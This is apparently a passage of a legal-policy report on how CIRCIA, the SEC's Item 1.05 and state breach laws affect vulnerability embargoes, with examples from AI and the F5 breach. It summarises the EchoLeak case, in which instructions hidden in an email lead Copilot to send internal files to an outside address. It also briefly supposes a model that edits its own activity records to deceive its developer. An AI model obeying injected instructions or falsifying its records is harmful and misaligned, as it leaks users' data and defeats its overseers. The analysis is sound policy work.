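The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. It does not bind private companies yet because, under the U.S. Code, the duty begins only on the dates that CISA sets in a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA does not appear to have announced the final rule by early December.

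The rule is more than a year late. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the new September target, after a funding lapse had delayed public meetings on the rule. At those meetings, companies objected to the 72-hour deadline and to how much they would have to report by then, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). In October, the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that the final draft was not public and that it was unclear how far CISA had changed its proposal.

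CISA can change only part of the proposed rule. The statute fixes the 72-hour deadline and requires each report to describe any vulnerabilities the attacker exploited. The list of who must report and most of the technical detail come from the proposal and could still change.

### Who would have to report

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), covers any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that exceeds the small-business size limit for its industry. It also covers smaller organisations that meet certain criteria, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) cites CISA's estimate that the rule could cover 316,000 organisations. The state AI laws, by comparison, apply to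 a handful of developers.

The criteria do not mention AI, but most large AI developers would probably be covered because they belong to the information technology sector and are too big to be small businesses. A smaller developer would be covered if it knowingly sold software or services to the federal government, or if it sold software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources", which seems to describe a coding agent that runs commands on a customer's machine. A start-up that offers only a chatbot on its own website, and has no government customers, might not be covered.

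CIRCIA would also cover many companies that use AI but don't develop it. This would partly close the gap that Matias and Zhang criticised in New York's law, but only for cyber incidents.

Some finders would be covered too, since the proposal includes universities whose students receive federal aid. Such a university would have to report a serious break-in at its security lab, even if the intruder took only embargoed reports about companies' products. Congress evidently had this kind of theft in mind, since the statute requires CISA, when deciding who must report, to consider what could follow if an intruder obtained "sensitive cybersecurity vulnerability information".

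### What starts the 72 hours

The deadline runs from when an organisation "reasonably believes" that a covered cyber incident has occurred, which is close to the test in Illinois. CISA accepts that an organisation may need limited time for preliminary analysis before forming that belief.

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually jeopardizes" an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. Discovering a flaw does not meet this definition, however dangerous the flaw is. The incident must also be substantial, meaning that it leads to at least one of these:

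- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised cloud provider, another company that hosts its data, or the supply chain

CIRCIA covers incidents even if nobody was hurt, so it would almost certainly cover the kind of model-weight theft that the state laws leave out. CISA lists the unauthorised removal of sensitive data among its examples of a substantial incident.

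Some active exploitation would still go unreported. In one of CISA's examples, a company knows of a flaw it has not been able to patch, so it watches for attempts to exploit it. An attacker gets in, but the company detects and stops the attack before much happens. CISA thinks this would probably not be a substantial incident.

The previous section's example of a model that edits its own activity records is harder to classify. The proposed definition does not require a human attacker, and altered records are arguably a loss of integrity, but the developer could reasonably argue that the loss was not substantial. The developer might then have to report the deception to California, New York and Illinois but not to CISA.

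The organisation that has to report may also not be a party to the embargo. Suppose someone had used EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, to steal a hospital's files. The hospital would have to report the theft, but it would never have agreed to keep EchoLeak secret and might not know that anyone else had. Microsoft might also have had to report, since it ran the service, but its duty would be much less clear. Under CISA's proposal, a cloud provider would not have to report just because a customer had suffered a substantial incident. It would have to report only if it suffered one itself, for instance because the harm to its customers added up to a serious disruption of its own business.

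### What the report must say about the flaw

The statute requires a description of the exploited vulnerabilities, the defences that were in place and the attacker's methods, wherever these apply. The proposal goes further and asks for the specific products and versions in which the vulnerabilities were found. For the hospital, the report might look like this:

| The proposal asks for | What the hospital might submit |
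|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities exploited, with product and version | Microsoft 365 Copilot follows instructions hidden in incoming email |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The attacker emailed an employee, and Copilot sent internal files to an outside address |
| Indicators of compromise (traces the attack left) | The attacker's email, and the address that received the files |
| Defences in place | The email filter that let the message through |
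| Response so far, and how well it worked | The hospital has switched Copilot off |

The third row is the most dangerous. The proposal lists suspicious emails among the indicators of compromise, and in an attack like EchoLeak the email contains the exploit. Anyone who obtained a copy could change the destination address and try the exploit on another organisation. The state laws require a "short and plain statement", whereas a CIRCIA report could contain about as much detail as a finder sends to a developer.

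An organisation has to supply only the information it has, so a report filed at the 72-hour deadline may contain little detail. It must then promptly send a supplemental report whenever it learns something substantial, until it notifies CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. This duty to add details applies while the flaw is likely to be unfixed, whereas a developer reporting to a state can withhold technical details until its users are safe.

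CISA already collects some of this information from organisations that report voluntarily. In November 2026, it introduced a more detailed form that records attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques. According to Mascellino, CISA did not say whether it would use the same form under CIRCIA.

### How the law treats good-faith research

Most security research would not need an exclusion, because finding a flaw and showing that it can be exploited seldom causes a substantial incident. But sometimes a test goes wrong and takes down a service or exposes real data. The statute excludes such an event if someone caused it in good faith "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator" of the system.

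CISA reads "specific request" broadly. It would count a bug bounty programme, which pays finders for reports, or a published policy that invites people to test a system. But the invitation must have come before the discovery. If an uninvited finder caused a substantial incident, the affected organisation would have to report it, even if the finder meant well and told the organisation at once. The finder would not have to report, because the duty falls only on an organisation that experiences an incident.

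CISA expects such cases to be rare, reasoning that good-faith researchers should stop once they have demonstrated a flaw. Stopping in time is easier with ordinary software than with AI. A finder who plants hidden instructions to see whether an assistant will leak data may not control how much or whose data it leaks. The invitation may also be too narrow. If a developer's policy invites tests of its servers but doesn't mention the behaviour of its models, it is doubtful whether a finder who manipulated a model was responding to a specific request.

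The owner of the tested system can make the request even when the test harms someone else. If a cloud provider commissions a test that accidentally cuts off its customers, neither the provider nor the customers have to report. So an AI developer that wants to spare its customers these filings should publish a broad testing policy in advance.

### What protects a report from outsiders

The protections are in title 6, section 681e of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, and are considerably stronger than those in the state AI laws.

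The public-records exemption covers the federal Freedom of Information Act and every state, tribal and local equivalent. Unlike the states' own exemptions, it still applies when a report passes between the federal government and a state, so a journalist should not be able to get the hospital's report from either government. The exemption applies automatically, but an organisation that also wants CISA to treat the report as its commercial and proprietary information has to mark it that way.

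Filing a report does not waive any legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Without this rule, a company that included its lawyers' analysis in a report might lose the right to withhold it from an opponent in court, because sharing privileged advice with an outsider can end the privilege. A company could also worry that describing its systems to the government would weaken its trade-secret claims.

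Courts and regulators may not receive the report in evidence, and an opponent in a lawsuit cannot demand a copy. The same applies to drafts and other documents created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. This protection does not cover the underlying logs, or an investigator's report that the company would have commissioned anyway. A plaintiff can therefore still find out about the flaw, but only from the original records. Hoefer's point that candid reports help plaintiffs applies much less here than under the state laws, so a company's lawyers have less reason to keep the description vague.

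Under the regulatory-use bar, no federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate a company, or bring an enforcement action against it, using information obtained solely from the company's report to CISA. But a regulator that learns the same facts from a news story or the company's other filings can use them. Governments can also draw on the reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

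The bar does not protect a company from a government body that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. A developer that relies on such an arrangement to avoid a second filing could therefore lose the bar's protection. California, New York and Illinois can all designate a federal standard in place of their own. If California designated CIRCIA for some incidents, it would arguably be giving that express permission, and could then use a developer's CISA report against it. New York would receive its own copy of any report filed under a designated standard, so its information would no longer come solely from CISA. Neither state is likely to designate CIRCIA alone, because a cyber reporting law does not cover a model that deceives its developer.

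Companies that report voluntarily get most of these protections, apparently even before the final rule, because the statute delays only the compulsory duties. CISA's November announcement mentioned an older scheme, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, instead of these protections. A finder who tells CISA about a flaw that nobody has exploited would have to rely on some other protection, because CIRCIA's voluntary route is for cyber incidents and ransom payments.

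### Staying silent to protect an embargo

CIRCIA has no equivalent of the states' $1 million penalties for failing to report. If CISA has reason to believe that an organisation has not reported a covered cyber incident, it can send a request for information. If the reply is late or inadequate, CISA can issue a subpoena, though no sooner than 72 hours after the request. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that holds federal contracts could lose them.

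A company would be making a serious mistake if it said nothing until its developer had fixed the flaw, because it would keep the flaw secret for only a few more weeks and then hand over the same details with less legal protection. Under the proposal, an answer to CISA's first request gets the same protections as a report, but information that CISA obtains by subpoena gets none of those in section 681e. CISA could give that information to prosecutors or to a federal regulator for use against the company. The information would also lose its public-records exemption, leaving only the ordinary exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

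### The missing principles on sharing vulnerabilities

Section 681e also requires CISA's director to develop principles on when and how information about vulnerabilities in incident reports may be shared. This provision could matter more to embargoes than all the others. The principles must be consistent with common industry best practices and with US and international standards, which presumably include the usual practice of giving a vendor time to prepare a fix.

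These principles do not seem to exist yet. The statute sets no deadline for them, none of the 20 sections of the proposed rule contains them, and CISA does not appear to have published them anywhere else. CISA could publish them with the final rule or later.

Until they do, no published rule covers how CISA will treat the embargo when a company reports an embargoed flaw. The company could say in the report that the flaw is unfixed, give the publication date and ask CISA not to share the details before then. CISA regularly works with finders and vendors and would understand the request, but the statute does not require it to agree.

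The principles should also settle who tells the developer. In the EchoLeak example, the hospital reports the flaw to CISA, but neither has a clear duty to tell Microsoft. The statute lists "technology providers" among those CISA should share information with, but does not say that the maker of the flawed product should be told first. This would hardly matter if the finder had already reported the flaw to Microsoft, but if attackers had found it on their own, Microsoft might be the last to learn of it.

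### How the information spreads

Within 24 hours of receiving a report, CISA must make the information available to the federal departments that oversee the affected sector, and to any other federal agencies that the president or a delegate considers appropriate. The U.S. Code does not limit how many other agencies can be included. Any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must also send it to CISA within 24 hours. These requirements are part of a wider effort to coordinate federal reporting, which the National Cyber Director has said the final rule will respect, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

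Agencies may use the information only to protect systems, identify threats and vulnerabilities, respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protect children, and investigate or prosecute certain crimes. This list does not include gathering foreign intelligence, so an agency would struggle to justify keeping a flaw secret for its own spying. The list restricts what officials can do with a description of the flaw more than how many of them can read it.

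CISA must also review every report immediately to see whether it involves an ongoing threat or vulnerability. If it does, CISA must quickly send anonymised warnings and defensive advice to "appropriate stakeholders". Other parts of the statute name industry groups, state and local governments, security firms and researchers as recipients of CISA's information. CISA must also publish a quarterly report, but this contains only aggregated findings and is unlikely to expose a particular flaw.

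Anonymising a warning protects the victim but does little to preserve the embargo. CISA has to remove the hospital's name but can still name the product. Federal law defines the "cyber threat indicators" in these warnings broadly enough to include a security vulnerability itself. Even careful advice to block emails with a certain kind of hidden text would reveal roughly how EchoLeak worked.

CISA still has good reason to warn people. By the time a covered cyber incident has occurred, at least one attacker may already know about the flaw, and the finders' policies allow much faster publication in that situation. Anthropic's seven days, for example, is fairly close to CIRCIA's timetable. The trade-off depends mainly on whether the recipients can protect themselves. Hospitals that received a warning about Copilot could switch it off until Microsoft had a fix. If the only remedy is for the developer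 to retrain its model, a detailed warning mostly helps attackers, and CISA would do better to tell the developer first and give everyone else general advice.

### Storage, and the 2024 intrusion at CISA

The statute requires CISA to protect the reports at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, those whose compromise could do serious harm. CISA may choose the higher standard for "high impact" systems, whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm. It probably should, because the reports would include descriptions of unfixed flaws that attackers had already used successfully against hospitals, banks and power companies.

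An attacker has breached a comparable CISA system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. It held information from facilities that store dangerous chemicals, including assessments of their own security weaknesses. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, the attacker got into an Ivanti device that provided remote access to the tool and installed a program for running commands on the device. Ivanti had announced on 10 January that attackers were exploiting two flaws in the product, but did not release its first patches until 31 January. CISA was therefore using a product whose flaws were public but unpatched, a situation embargoes are meant to prevent.

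CISA found no evidence that the attacker had moved beyond the Ivanti device or taken any data from the tool. It said the data was encrypted and the attacker's type of access would not have exposed the keys. In June, it nonetheless warned the facilities that someone might have gained access to their submissions. These included lists of chemicals, assessments of weaknesses, site security plans and personal details submitted so that the government could check people for links to terrorism.

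The intrusion is evidence that attackers can reach the edge of a sensitive CISA system, but fairly weak evidence that they can steal the data inside. The encryption may have worked as intended. But the facilities waited about five months to learn that their weaknesses might have been exposed, which is longer than most embargoes last. A company whose unfixed flaw was in a stolen CIRCIA report would need to know within hours to rush out a fix or warn its customers.

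Better security at CISA would solve only part of this problem, because other agencies would have copies within a day. An attacker could target whichever agency protected its copy worst.

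## The SEC's four-day rule and the F5 breach

Under CIRCIA, companies will report to officials who must keep the details confidential. A company that has sold shares to the US public may also have to announce the same incident on a public website, where attackers can read the filing as soon as investors can. This duty comes from Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events between regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Item 1.05 in July 2023, and it took effect that December.

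A company must file within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by February 2025.

### The decision that starts the deadline

A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to invest. The SEC's final rule (2023) applied this ordinary test to cyber incidents and declined to add a dollar threshold, because an incident can damage a company's reputation long before anyone can estimate the harm in dollars. The SEC expects a company in doubt to favour investors, which usually means filing.

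Suppose a company discovers a break-in on 2 November 2026 and concludes on Monday 7 December that it is material. The filing is due on Friday 11 December. If the company had reached the same conclusion on 9 November, the filing would have been due almost a month earlier.

A company could abuse this by never getting round to the decision, so it must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC gave some examples of what it would consider unreasonable:

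- postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members
- rewriting the company's incident procedures to allow more time for assessing severity
- waiting for a complete investigation when intruders have plainly reached the company's most important systems or data

Even so, Item 1.05 leaves more room for an embargo than a deadline like Illinois's, which runs from a reasonable belief. A company can legitimately spend weeks working out what an intruder took, and its engineers can repair the flaw in the meantime. But the company is not allowed to prolong the investigation to give them more time.

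The SEC was also fairly lenient about late filings. A company that misses the deadline has broken the reporting rule, but it keeps its right to sell new shares using a short registration form, and the missed filing does not immediately expose it to liability under the main anti-fraud rule.

Some companies prefer to tell investors about an incident before deciding whether it is material, using Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements. Gerding (2024), then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, pointed out that such a company must still decide promptly whether the incident is material. If it is, the company must make a second filing under Item 1.05. A company with an unfixed flaw should be cautious about announcing voluntarily, since this alerts attackers before the law requires disclosure.

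### Unexploited flaws, accidents and other people's systems

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardises a company's information systems or the information on them. A flaw that nobody has exploited is therefore not by itself an incident. An occurrence that is only possible counts as a threat, so EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, was only a threat for Microsoft. Companies describe how they manage material risks from threats once a year, and can do so in general terms.

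An incident can require a filing before it has caused harm. The SEC gave the example of stolen intellectual property, which may do a company little damage on the day of the theft but a great deal once the thief sells it. If someone copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would have a strong reason to file, even if nobody was hurt.

The SEC's definition of an incident also covers accidents. If a flaw causes an AI assistant to show one customer's files to another, the company must assess whether the incident is material, even though there was no attacker. A finder's experiment could also require this assessment, because the SEC's definition lacks CIRCIA's exclusion for good-faith research. A test that the company approved would hardly be unauthorised, but an accidental leak of real customer data during the test might be.

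The definition also covers systems that a company uses but does not own. Suppose the hospital in the earlier EchoLeak example belonged to a listed chain. The chain could not avoid filing just because the stolen files were on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft might not have to file, because a theft that is serious for a hospital chain can be minor for a company of Microsoft's size. The chain would then be disclosing an attack that exploited a flaw only Microsoft could fix.

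The chain can still warn Microsoft before it discloses the incident publicly. The SEC said that a company may warn others as soon as it discovers an incident, and that sharing information does not by itself mean the company has decided the incident is material. Some companies still thought the rule stopped them from saying more in private than they had said in their filing. Gerding (2024) set out to correct them in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents*. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* quotes his conclusion that nothing in Item 1.05 prohibits companies from sharing more in private. Companies must still follow Regulation FD, which limits what they can tell selected investors and market professionals before telling the public.

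### Leaving out technical detail

The SEC originally proposed that companies state whether an incident was continuing, whether they had fixed the problem and whether data had gone missing. Many companies objected that the answers would guide attackers, and that publicity about a weakness in a shared supplier could lead to attacks on its other customers. The SEC dropped all three requirements. A company now has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the material effects on its business.

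The SEC also added an instruction that lets a company omit specific or technical information about its planned response, its systems or "potential system vulnerabilities" if the detail would impede its response or repairs. This is the first of the rule's two exceptions, and a company can use it without asking permission.

The instruction protects the company's own response, whereas an embargo usually protects other people as well. Once the hospital chain had switched Copilot off, describing the attack would no longer impede its repairs, but it could endanger every other Copilot customer. To withhold those details, the chain would have to rely on the basic requirement, which covers only material aspects of the incident. Investors need to know about stolen patient records and likely lawsuits, but generally not how an attacker hid instructions in an email. Leaving out too much is risky, because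 the SEC has penalised companies for misleading statements about breaches.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* argued that cutting the detail did not solve the problem, because announcing an uncontained incident can still alert attackers to unpatched flaws. The SEC accepted that some risk remained and thought investors' need for timely information justified it. It also worried that while an incident is secret, employees who know about it, or the attackers themselves, can sell the company's shares before the price falls.

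For these reasons, the SEC refused requests to let companies wait until they had contained or repaired the damage. It also did not adopt a suggestion that companies file confidentially during a law enforcement investigation and publish the filing afterwards, which would have been the closest thing to an embargo.

The remaining danger depends on how the filing is worded. A filing that says an intruder stole customer records gives other attackers little help. If it adds that the intruder got in through a particular AI product, anyone with a capable model knows where to start looking for the flaw.

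### Asking the Attorney General for a delay

The second exception allows a company to postpone the whole filing, but only if the Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

| Delay | Maximum length | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days after the filing was due | National security or public safety |
| Second | 30 more days | National security or public safety |
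| Third, in extraordinary circumstances | 60 more days | National security only |
| Any further delay | Decided by the SEC | The Attorney General says that more time is necessary |

The first three periods add up to 120 days, which is longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline but shorter than the EchoLeak embargo of at least 131 days.

The guidelines that the Department of Justice (2023) issued for these requests look at the danger of the disclosure, not the danger of the incident. A cyberattack on a power station may be extremely dangerous while the news of it is fairly harmless. The department expects that companies can usually describe an incident in terms general enough to be safe. It lists four situations in which a company might have grounds for a delay:

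- Attackers probably used a technique that has no well-known mitigation, such as a flaw with no patch, and the filing could lead to more incidents.
- The affected system holds sensitive government information, and the filing would expose it to further attack.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system, and revealing that it knows of the incident would undermine the repair.
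- A government agency has told the company about a reason for secrecy, such as a confidential source or a planned operation against the attackers.

The first of these is close to the usual argument for an embargo. Developers often have no complete fix for an AI flaw, which may support a delay, but the department also considers whether there is any "other reasonably available mitigation". Switching off an AI assistant may be one, at least for organisations that can work without it. The further incidents would also have to endanger national security or public safety, so a flaw that only let attackers read people's shopping lists would not qualify, however hard it was to fix.

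A company that wants a delay should contact the FBI immediately, either directly or through another agency such as CISA, and explain what the filing could lead to. The Justice Department advises doing this well before the company finishes assessing whether the incident is material, because the Attorney General has only four business days to act once the company decides that it is. Consulting the department early does not in itself make an incident material, according to a staff answer in *Cybersecurity* (2023).

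Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks* explains that a company that has requested a delay must still file if it has received no answer by the deadline. If the Attorney General grants a delay and later decides that the danger has passed, the company has four business days to disclose the incident.

The Attorney General can also delay only part of a filing. In the Justice Department's example, a company discloses when an incident happened but withholds its nature or scope. A partial delay would often be better for an unfixed AI flaw, because investors would learn that something serious had happened while the method stayed secret, much as in Project Zero's early notices.

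Once the department has agreed to a delay, the SEC seems unlikely to question it. The telecoms company AT&T got delays in May and June 2024 before reporting an incident. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* noted that SEC staff later asked AT&T whether the incident was material but did not question the delay.

### What happened at F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect traffic to organisations' websites and applications. In 2025 the company discovered that an attacker working for a foreign state had broken into the systems where its engineers developed BIG-IP. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), the attacker had long-term access and took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the stolen files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

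The attacker had therefore stolen the information that an embargo is meant to protect. People who report flaws privately rely on the vendor to keep their reports safe, and a vendor's list of unfixed flaws is useful to anyone who wants to attack its customers.

F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August. On 12 September, the Justice Department decided that delaying disclosure was justified. F5 filed its 8-K on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery, and published fixes for BIG-IP at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) gives the same dates for the discovery and the filing.

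Government notices followed at once. Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025), published on 16 October, summarised CISA's emergency directive ED 26-01, which warned that the stolen source code could help the attacker exploit F5's products. The same day, NHS Digital (2025) raised its alert for British health organisations to high severity and told them to find all their F5 products, read F5's October security notification and install the latest versions.

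F5 does not say when it decided that the breach was material. The filing mentions only one decision by the Justice Department, and a first delay lasts at most 30 days from the original due date. If there was only one delay, the original due date was 15 September or later, because F5 filed on 15 October. F5 would then have decided that the breach was material on 9 September at the earliest, a month after learning of the intrusion. If there was a second delay that the filing does not mention, F5 could have decided earlier.

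On that reading, more than half of the 67 days passed before F5 had to file anything. It is hard to judge whether a month was too long. The SEC expects a quick decision when intruders reach a company's "crown jewels", and the source code of F5's main product seems to qualify. But F5 also had to find out which files the attacker had taken, and it does not say when it found out.

F5 also does not say which of the Justice Department's grounds applied. The first, at least as written, concerns the technique attackers used to get in, whereas F5's problem was what they took. The third seems a better fit, if the department regarded fixing BIG-IP as a repair to critical systems. It is also unclear who first wanted the delay. *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code*, from RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotels share security information, reports that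 F5 kept quiet at the department's request. The guidelines allow either a company or an agency to start the process.

### Whether the delay worked as an embargo

For the public, the delay worked much like an embargo. Other attackers did not learn from F5 that BIG-IP had a set of unfixed flaws, and customers could install the fixes on the day they heard about the theft. If F5 had filed in mid-September, before fixes were ready, the filing could have prompted attackers around the world to search BIG-IP for flaws, even if it contained no technical details.

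But an embargo normally assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw, and in this case one did, while F5's customers did not. If F5 had warned them in September, they could have restricted access to their BIG-IP devices and searched for signs of a break-in, even without a patch. The attacker would also have learned from the warning that F5 had noticed the breach, and might have used the stolen information quickly, before fixes arrived.

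F5 was not aware of anyone exploiting the undisclosed flaws, and knew of none that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by NHS Digital, had no indication that the theft had affected customers' networks. This makes the delay look reasonable, though customers might miss the activity of a skilled state attacker. But a senior US official quoted by Bloomberg Government warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises. If the government believed that in September, it had a strong reason to warn at least the most important customers privately, which Item 1.05 would have allowed.

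If outside researchers had reported any of the flaws stolen from F5, they would have wanted to know that their embargo had already failed, but neither Item 1.05 nor the Justice Department's guidelines require a company to tell them.

Most companies could not expect the delay F5 received. F5's products protect networks that governments care about, and its attacker worked for a foreign state. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Department of Justice material cybersecurity incident delay determination guidelines* concluded that delays would be unavailable in most incidents. A company that makes AI tools for shops or advertisers would struggle to show any danger to the public, even if it had promised a finder 90 days of silence. The finder cannot apply for a delay, since the Justice Department's guidelines provide only for requests from companies and government agencies. A company that waits until the third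 business day to call the FBI will probably run out of time.

### The petition to rescind Item 1.05

In 2025, a group of banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, along with the matching requirement for foreign companies on Form 6-K. They argued that public filings undermine the confidential reports that banks and other critical businesses make to the government, and that the Attorney General's delay is too narrow and complicated to help. They also said criminals use the rule for extortion. In November 2023, before the rule was in force, a ransomware gang called AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a company it had attacked, had not disclosed the breach.

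The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* includes a joint reply sent in July 2025 by Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Secure Resilient Future Foundation. The SEC's 2023 argument is probably the best one for keeping Item 1.05. CIRCIA's confidential reports help the government respond to attacks, but shareholders cannot read them, and companies disclosed too little when they had more choice.

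The banks have a reasonable point about unfixed flaws, but rescinding the rule seems drastic. F5 kept its flaws secret under the existing rule. Companies with a dangerous flaw and no obvious connection to national security have the most reason to complain. A wider delay provision would help them, and investors would still get the news eventually.

Item 1.05 remains in force, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed rescinding it. But the agency is reviewing its disclosure rules more generally, and in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked the public for ideas by 13 April on how to avoid requiring companies to disclose immaterial information. Regulation S-K governs companies' annual descriptions of how they manage cyber risks, whereas Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K. Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*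 reports one suggestion to simplify those annual descriptions.

The review had expanded to include executive pay by November. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) called that month's proposal the most sweeping change to the pay rules since 2006. The SEC could still review Item 1.05, but companies have to comply with it in the meantime.

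### Which AI developers have to file

Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were already public companies when Item 1.05 took effect. Two major AI developers have joined them this year. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on 18 November, the day the SEC declared its registration statement effective, and expected Nasdaq trading to begin the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion.

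The duty to file 8-Ks begins when a registration statement takes effect, so Item 1.05 has applied to Anthropic since 18 November. Before that, the company had a looser duty to consider whether any cyber risks or incidents were material enough to include in the registration statement.

Foreign developers with shares listed in the US often have a lighter duty. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reports on Form 6-K. It has to report a material incident on that form only if it has disclosed the incident abroad, to a stock exchange, or to its shareholders.

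Anthropic could one day be in much the same position as F5, but with flaws in other companies' software. It looks for such flaws, so it may at any time hold many reports of unfixed ones. If an attacker stole those reports, Anthropic would have to decide whether the theft was material to its own investors, and it could have to announce the theft while the vendors were still writing patches. It could leave out the product names, which investors would hardly need. It would have a fairly good argument for a delay if hospitals or power companies used the affected software. The vendors would have no say in the filing, although Anthropic could warn them privately before publishing anything.

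A developer that has never registered securities with the SEC has no duty under Item 1.05, but its customers may. The rule covers systems that a company uses, even if it doesn't own them, so a bank that suffered a material loss through a private developer's model would have to file an 8-K. The developer might learn only from that filing that its unfixed flaw was public.

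## State breach notification laws and the Salesloft Drift thefts

If the thieves in the last example also took personal information, the bank would have to write to the people affected, whether or not the loss mattered to its investors. Every state has a breach notification law that requires this. The law firm Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements* counts 54 US jurisdictions with such laws, including the District of Columbia and three territories.

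California and New York both used to require notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". New York added a 30-day limit in December 2024, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025) called the older, open-ended standard insufficient.

### What starts the 30 days

State breach notification duties depend on what happened to the data, regardless of which flaw, if any, let the thief in. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), requires a business to notify residents if an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if the business reasonably believes that someone did. The New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) covers access as well as acquisition,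 so the deadline can also start when an intruder reads a record without copying it.

Both laws cover only a narrow set of information, usually a name combined with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number or medical information. A username or email address also counts if the thief gets the password with it. A name, job title and work email address do not count, and neither do a model's weights, so the theft of an AI developer's best model would not by itself require a notice.

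A finder can accidentally start the notification deadline. Both states exempt good-faith access by a company's employees and agents, but neither mentions outside researchers. If a finder tests an AI assistant and it returns a stranger's medical records, the company may have to notify that stranger within 30 days, even if it has agreed to a 90-day embargo. The company could argue that a finder in its bug bounty programme was its agent, but that would be harder to argue for an uninvited finder. Finders can mostly avoid the problem by testing on their own accounts with made-up data.

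When a supplier's breach exposes data that another company owns, the supplier must tell the owner, and the owner must tell the public. California requires the supplier to notify the owner "immediately following discovery". Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that the owner's 30-day deadline runs from the supplier's notice.

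New York's law is less clear. A supplier must also tell the customer that owns the data immediately, and within 30 days at most. The customer's own 30 days run from when "the breach has been discovered", but the law does not specify by whom. If the supplier's discovery counts, a supplier that took the full 30 days would leave the customer no time. A court would more likely count from the customer's discovery, but a cautious customer would ask when the supplier found out.

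### What a notice contains and who can read it

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for telling residents | 30 calendar days from discovery or notification | 30 days from discovery |
| Description of the incident | A general one, if the company can give it | Not required |
| Other main contents | Types of information taken, date of the breach, whether police delayed the notice | Types of information taken, contact details for agencies that help victims |
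| Officials to notify | Attorney General, if more than 500 residents receive a notice | Attorney General, Department of State and State Police, if any resident receives one |
| Grounds for delay | Police request; determining the scope of the breach and restoring the system | Police request |

New York also requires some companies to report breaches to its Department of Financial Services. The December 2024 amendment seemed to apply this to every business, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *New York Tightens Breach Clock*, but a second amendment in February 2025 limited it to firms the department regulates.

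These notices are even less confidential than an SEC filing that omits technical details, because they go to ordinary people who may show them to anyone. The company must also send California's Attorney General a sample copy within 15 days of notifying residents, and the statute expressly excludes that copy from one public-records exemption. Anyone can search the samples by company name or download the whole list on the Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* page. A notice could therefore be on a government website 45 days after the company discovers the breach.

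The required contents of a notice, however, pose little risk to an embargo. California requires a "general description" of the incident, but not the product's name, its version or the method of attack. A company could probably satisfy this requirement by writing that an intruder had used a supplier's software to copy customer records.

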